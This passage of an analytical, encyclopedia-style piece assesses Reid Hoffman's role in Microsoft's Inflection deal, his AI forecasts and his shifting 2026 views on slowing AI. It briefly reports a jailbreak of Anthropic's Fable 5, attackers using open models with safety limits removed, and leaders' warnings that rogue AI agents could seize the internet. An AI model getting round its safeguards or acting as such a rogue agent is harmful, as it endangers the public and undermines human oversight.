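Hoffman was a director of Microsoft, which was making the payment, and a co-founder, director and investor at Inflection, which was receiving it. Greylock had also invested in Inflection. As a Microsoft director, he had a duty to get good value for its shareholders, but his Inflection stake gained from a higher price. Three months earlier, a Fortune (2023) article partly about Hoffman had called this sort of conflict particularly sensitive. US securities rules require companies to tell shareholders about significant transactions with a firm in which a director is involved.

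Robison wrote that Hoffman would no doubt have had to recuse himself from an outright acquisition, but that this deal's unusual form made it unclear how it had come about. Microsoft's directors received papers dated 12 March about the deal. The Competition and Markets Authority cites those papers but doesn't say whether Hoffman took part, so he may have recused himself properly.

Later that year Microsoft told shareholders, in its *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting*, that Hoffman and every other board nominee except chief executive Satya Nadella were independent. Nasdaq's rule on business dealings excludes a director who is an executive, partner or controlling shareholder of a firm that receives large payments from the company. A co-founder with a board seat and a minority stake can therefore pass that test and still gain a good deal from a transaction.

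Shareholders still re-elected Hoffman to Microsoft's board in 2025, with 99.07 percent of the vote, according to Microsoft (2025). In June 2026 he decided not to stand again, and Reuters (2026) reported that Microsoft said there had been no disagreement. The Next Web (2026) listed the Inflection deal among the conflicts that had built up during his time on the board, but Hoffman said he was leaving to get back to running a company.

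### What regulators decided

The deal's structure raised the suspicion that Microsoft had designed it to avoid merger control. Microsoft told the UK regulator that it had only hired people on the open market, and that employees plus a licence were "bare assets" rather than a business. The regulator considered the deal a merger because the team arrived with its shared knowledge, working habits and plans intact, and carried on developing consumer AI under a new owner. It also thought that hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as a merger even without a licence.

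The regulator claimed the power to intervene but cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. It judged that losing Pi would not harm competition because the chatbot was small and unlikely to grow, the same weakness that had pushed Inflection into the deal.

The European Commission dropped its review in September 2024, after the EU's highest court limited its power to examine deals that national authorities could not review themselves. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded that November that the transaction was a merger, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to have jurisdiction. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. The agency had announced no finding by the end of 2024.

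The British and German decisions matter more as precedents than for their effect on Microsoft. They showed large companies that hiring a startup's whole team can count as a merger. But a regulator that considers only lost competition will probably approve such a deal whenever the startup is already failing, even if fewer independent companies are left to train advanced models.

### Inflection, Pi and Suleyman after the deal

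Inflection continued under a new chief executive, the former Mozilla executive Sean White, who turned it towards selling customised AI to other companies. Hoffman stayed on as a director. In August 2024 Inflection capped free users' messages to Pi to reduce the strain on its chips, and let them export their conversations. That November White told TechCrunch that Inflection had stopped competing to build next-generation models. Rivlin, in *AI Valley*, had loved Pi, but by 2025 he was calling it "just a ghost in the machine".

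Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division responsible for the Copilot assistant and other consumer products. The job gave him a second chance to build a personal AI, with far more money. In November 2025 he set up a team to work on superintelligence. In March 2026, two years after he left Inflection, Microsoft put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of Copilot, and Suleyman concentrated on building models.

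### Hoffman's product forecasts

Hoffman made several predictions about AI products while promoting Pi. In May 2023 he told Cowen that "the AI personal assistant for everything you do is upon us". That was wrong at the time, since his own company's assistant could not write code. More than a year later, the UK regulator found that developers were still in the early stages of building assistants that could carry out tasks such as online purchases. Hoffman was about two years early, but his prediction of where the industry was going was very good. By June 2026 ChatGPT's app had a billion monthly users, according to a Reuters report linked in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026).

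Hoffman also told Cowen they were "quite some ways away" from sending AI assistants to record a podcast in their place. In April 2024, less than a year later, he published a video interview with "Reid AI", a digital double of himself trained on his books, speeches and podcasts. It was a demonstration rather than a real replacement, but it showed that his estimate had been too cautious.

Hoffman also expected assistants to do people's informational tasks, such as research and summaries, within two to five years, or between May 2025 and May 2028 counting from Pi's launch. Chatbots met the forecast at the early end of that period or slightly before it. In spring 2025, Rivlin described models that produced a five-page report in seconds. He did not expect AI agents to book flights or handle calendars by the end of that year, but Hoffman's forecast covered only informational tasks.

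His prediction of "many providers" is only half right, because there are plenty of chatbots but most people use one of a few. Pearl gives Sensor Tower's market shares for the end of May 2026 as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Grok, Perplexity, Meta AI and DeepSeek together had about 5 percent.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The top three companies alone give a total of about 3,030, and US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But the market was becoming less concentrated, as Hoffman had expected. ChatGPT's share had fallen from more than half at the start of the year, and Claude's monthly users had grown 640 percent in a year, compared with 62 percent for ChatGPT. Hoffman also thought that people would use different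 chatbots for different roles in their lives, as they do with friends, but market shares don't measure whether they do.

The forecast about refusal is the hardest to score. Cowen asked what share of Americans would take an "Amish kind of approach" and neither use the new AI nor let their children use it. Hoffman guessed 20 to 25 percent at first, falling to 5 percent, but gave no date. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. This is little evidence about refusal, because the other 66 percent included people who had not got round to it or used something else. QuitGPT, a campaign that claimed four million supporters in 2026, is also little evidence, because it was boycotting one company over a Pentagon contract rather than rejecting AI. Hoffman could still be right, but a fair test needs a survey that separates people who refuse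 AI from people who merely do not use it.

Hoffman was therefore mostly right about the product category, but this did little to help Inflection. If personal assistants from many companies were going to be everywhere, each company needed to give people a reason to choose its own, and Pi's was its manner. The assistants that won also wrote code and did people's work, which was closer to the "chief of staff" that Inflection had first planned.

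One of Inflection's founders told Rivlin that none of the startups in consumer AI would "make it" in the next five to ten years. By mid-2026 that looked too pessimistic, because two startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, together had more than half of the assistant market. The founder was right that a startup could not pay to compete alone, since both had needed billions from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But Anthropic had also found enough paying business customers to alarm OpenAI by late 2025. Inflection's plans for business customers were still at an early stage when Microsoft hired the people who would have carried them out.

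## Acceptance of existential risk and resistance to slowing down in 2026

In late 2025 Hoffman called letters asking for a pause in AI development "frankly dumb". Less than a year later, he applauded a proposal to slow down, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made on 12 September 2026. AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei, and that all three wanted stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight.

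In *AI for All Americans*, an essay he posted four days later, Hoffman (2026) wrote that AI carries "genuine existential risk". He summarised Amodei's plan as slowing advances in the most powerful models, putting independent evaluators inside laboratories and coordinating government safety requirements. He called the plan "a serious attempt to reconcile technological leadership with safety" and Altman's agreement "another step in the right direction".

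The word "genuine" does not show how large he thinks the risk is, and he had already told Aza Raskin that the chance was above zero. But his tone towards people who worry about it had changed. In January 2025 he had said that academics who found large models frightening did not understand how scale worked. Now he wrote that many experts were wrestling with the problem "in good faith", and noted that researchers had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over it. He also thought the public's distrust was reasonable. If the people building AI warn that others may lose their jobs or lives because of it, he wrote, they "cannot then ask the public to welcome AI on faith".

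### The dual mandate

Hoffman objected that Amodei's plan left open how ordinary Americans would benefit. He argued that if companies and governments can negotiate when AI is safe enough to advance, they can also negotiate what people get out of it. He proposed a "dual mandate" for American policy of prosperity for the many and American leadership in AI, both while keeping Americans safe. He thought decisions over the next 36 months would determine the winners and losers.

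In the United States the phrase usually refers to the Federal Reserve, which must aim for both maximum employment and stable prices. Those goals sometimes conflict, because raising interest rates to control inflation can reduce employment. Hoffman's goals can conflict too, since a slowdown that made AI safer might also shrink America's lead over China. He rejected a complete moratorium by "the well-intentioned", writing that it would move power towards "less accountable hands", much the same reason he had given Raskin. The hard cases are limited slowdowns that give up part of the lead in return for more safety.

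He was more specific about the benefits in an interview with the Washington Post that week. Sputnik's *美媒：领英联合创始人呼吁向怀疑者展示人工智能的好处* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the Russian state news agency, reports that he proposed free AI assistants to help Americans with medical, educational and legal problems. He wanted government and industry to provide these benefits from the start, rather than after a difficult transition that might take a generation. He also seems to have urged caution about slowing development. He accepted that attackers could use AI for hacking and biological weapons, but said it could also strengthen cyber defence and speed up vaccine research. Because the summary is translated and comes from state media, it is weak evidence of his exact position, but it matches what he said elsewhere.

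### Praise for pacing and doubts about slowing

On 7 December 2026 Hoffman told the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference, "Next year is going to be a cyber hurricane". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman predicts a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*, reports that Hoffman thought it had already started. He cited a series of attacks in October that heated supermarket refrigerators across France. He guessed that Iran was responsible and had probably used open-weights models, which anyone can download, with their safety limits removed. France has blamed a unit tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it.

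The interviewer asked whether AI's skill at mathematics meant that people would have to rewrite the internet's encryption. Hoffman put the chance at "above 0%", a claim very unlikely to be wrong. A week earlier, Anthropic had published an AI-discovered attack on some of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break current US standards, but expected it to improve.

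Hoffman still did not think developers should slow down. He said people hope that slowing down will let them predict the future perfectly, but "it's not by slowing down we get better predictive abilities." He wanted companies to keep developing AI for cybersecurity and to direct the computing power towards defence.

His September praise and his December doubts are compatible if he thinks slowing down has other benefits, such as giving evaluators time to test a model before its successor arrives. They are also compatible if he favours a slowdown that the leading laboratories and governments agree on, and opposes one that only careful developers would observe. But Lichtenberg's summary is that Hoffman "still doesn't want anyone to slow down". If that is accurate, it contradicts the essay, where Hoffman described Amodei's plan as a call "to slow advances". The contradiction is likely but not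 certain, because the quoted remarks are narrower than Lichtenberg's summary.

The argument about prediction is weak because people can benefit from a slower pace without perfect foresight. If some measure of AI ability doubles every four months, someone planning a year ahead must prepare for systems eight times as capable. At half that speed, they would have to prepare for systems less than three times as capable, which is easier. Hoffman also said that encryption built into chips is "slower and harder to fix" than software, which is a reason to want more time before attackers get better tools.

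### What changed since 2023

Hoffman seems to have changed his conclusion. In May 2023 he told Cowen, on Conversations with Tyler, that he was "an advocate for acceleration" partly because moving fast was safer. In September 2026 he criticised "extreme accelerationists" and listed "speed is safety" among their beliefs. In Fortune's (2025) version of a January 2025 interview, he answered "I do" when asked whether he agreed with Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley that it was time to ease up on regulating technology. Twenty months later he applauded a plan that included government safety requirements.

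A sceptic could argue that only Hoffman's wording changed. He put no number on the risk, his applause for Amodei committed him to nothing, and within three months he was again arguing against slowing down. His objection to the accelerationists was mostly about fairness, so someone could accept it and still believe that speed is safe. He wrote that they rarely volunteer to bear the burden themselves and have little to offer a worker who loses a job in 2027.

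The change was mainly in emphasis, because most of what he accepted in 2026 has precedents. At the December 2023 Fortune conference where he warned against fumbling the future, he also said "we need to pay attention" to the risks, according to Fortune (2023). In early 2025, Knowledge at Wharton described bloomers, the group he puts himself in, as "driving forward while tapping the brakes". He had also supported outside auditing of AI companies before he praised independent evaluators.

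In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on security grounds. That month, in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, Hoffman criticised the order as unprincipled and unpredictable, but said that governments should intervene against major threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism "when we need to".

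Hoffman's applause for slowing down is the part hardest to reconcile with his earlier views. In 2023 he said he would not impose a pause even if he were a government. However, his main objection to pause letters was that careful developers would stop while others carried on. That objection is weaker when the heads of competing laboratories say they agree and want governments involved, though it still applies to China. He therefore seems to have become more open to a coordinated slowdown, while his opposition to a moratorium and his reasons for it stayed the same.

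### The reversal on electricity prices

His change of position on data centres was much clearer. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman says AI is going to be blamed* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that rising electricity costs had "no correlation with the data centers". In September he wrote that costs were "up 20% because of data centers in places like New Jersey". He attributed the denial of this link to accelerationists, although he had denied it himself in April.

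The evidence from New Jersey was already public when Hoffman spoke in April, although he could have said that the effect was local and did not appear in national figures. The state's Board of Public Utilities had announced in February 2025 that household bills would rise by 17 to 20 percent that June. The rise followed an auction in which the regional grid paid power plants $14.7 billion to be available when needed. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres. Data centres were probably the main cause of the increase, though not the only one, so Hoffman's September statement was much closer to the truth than his April one.

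His view of local opposition to data centres softened too. In Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, he called Senator Bernie Sanders's opposition to them "stupid", arguing that Canada would get the economic benefit instead. In September he wrote that communities should decide whether to accept a data centre and on what terms. He said they were right to reject a deal that combined a thirty-year tax break, a non-disclosure agreement and higher bills for new transmission lines. He still thought blocking projects outright would send them elsewhere.

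He has not reversed a related argument about jobs. In both April and June, he blamed graduates' difficulty finding work mostly on "global turbulence" rather than AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, contrasted this with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating about 16,000 net American jobs a month in April and 11,000 in June. These losses are small in a workforce of about 170 million, so Hoffman may be right about most graduates, but Goldman found that young workers bore a disproportionate share of them.

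### The 2023 claims about capability

In May 2023, Cowen asked Hoffman how likely a new "AI winter" was, meaning a decade of building applications with no model much better than GPT-4. Hoffman said the chance of not getting at least five years of "really interesting progress" rounded to zero. This forecast runs until May 2028 and was easy to get right, because he also counted better products built on existing models as progress.

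He also made a firmer forecast, which proved correct, that the chance of no more astounding advances was "very low". For example, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December 2026, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

In the same interview, Hoffman said that Altman often expects something "tomorrow" that Hoffman doubts will arrive even in Altman's lifetime. He did not specify a technology, so he might have meant superintelligence, but he could equally have meant fusion power, in which Altman had invested heavily and which Hoffman had agreed would be slow. Altman was 38 at the time, so even a specific version of the forecast could take half a century to confirm. The remark therefore cannot be scored as a forecast, and it is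 not evidence that Hoffman expected AI to progress slowly.

### Whether more capable models are safer

Hoffman's claim that larger models are more sophisticated and therefore safer is harder to check, because safety depends on how bad failures are as well as how often they happen. A new model that misbehaves an eighth as often as the one it replaces is safer overall only if its average failure is less than eight times as harmful.

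Lichtenberg reported in June that the government's order against Anthropic that month followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic was already working on the flaw, and cybersecurity experts widely criticised the government's response as disproportionate, so the episode is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. But the model's sophistication had not prevented the jailbreak, and officials would have had less reason to worry about the same flaw in a weaker model.

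Safeguards also do not help once an attacker removes them. If Hoffman guessed correctly about the French refrigerators, the attackers used models without safety limits, so it did not matter how well the original versions recognised dangerous requests. The people building the most capable systems do not seem to find capability reassuring either. In September, according to AFP, AI leaders warned that rapid advances could let rogue agents seize the internet. None of these cases measures how often models fail, so Hoffman may still be right that larger models fail less often.

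### Whether AI has helped defenders more

In 2023 Hoffman argued that faster progress would make people safer because AI would help defenders. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The reported rise fits Hoffman's early warnings about bad actors and releasing model weights, and it makes his "cyber hurricane" forecast for 2027 plausible.

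The report gives less support to his case for speed. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Defenders could therefore have coped mainly through ordinary measures, such as installing updates, that do not require a more advanced model. The report does not measure how much AI helped defenders, so it does not establish which side gained more. But it suggests that slower model development would have done little to weaken defenses against these particular attacks.

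### Hoffman's financial interests

Hoffman has a good deal of money invested in AI. He is an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which had filed to go public by June 2026. He also co-founded Manas AI, a drug discovery company launched in January 2025. He told an interviewer that its pitch deck describes the company as a "factory for creating monopolies", meaning the legal monopolies that drug patents provide.

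Hoffman said he was leaving Microsoft's board because of Manas. He told the company of his decision on 2 June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026) quotes him as seeing "such progress with Manas" that he wanted to be a founder again. His term ran until the shareholder meeting in December, according to *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026). Leaving removed a formal conflict of interest, but he called himself "a friend and an ally" of Microsoft and said he would continue to help.

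These investments may shape his views. He rejected a pause when campaigners proposed one, but praised a slowdown after the heads of two companies he had invested in supported it. His position on sharing AI's profits also suits an investor. In the June interview he liked the idea of a national investment fund for AI, but said that simply taking a percentage of the companies would be "destructive to the entire system". He preferred that the government buy shares at the latest market price, which would cost existing investors much less. Lichtenberg said in June that Hoffman had "a vested interest" in his opinions about competing AI companies.

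The reply is that Hoffman's motives do not make his argument wrong. If careless developers would carry on during a pause, that is a problem for a pause, whoever points it out. His interests also don't reliably predict his views. A slowdown could delay the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could also protect them from newer competitors, so an investor might support or oppose it. He has also criticised the tax breaks and secrecy agreements that many AI companies want for data centres.

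His interests matter more when he asks people to trust his judgement than when he makes claims anyone can check, such as whether electricity prices rose. His case for keeping careful companies ahead depends on those companies being careful, and few outsiders can see how carefully a laboratory tests its models. Amodei's plan includes independent evaluators, who would be better placed to vouch for this than Hoffman, an investor in two of the companies.
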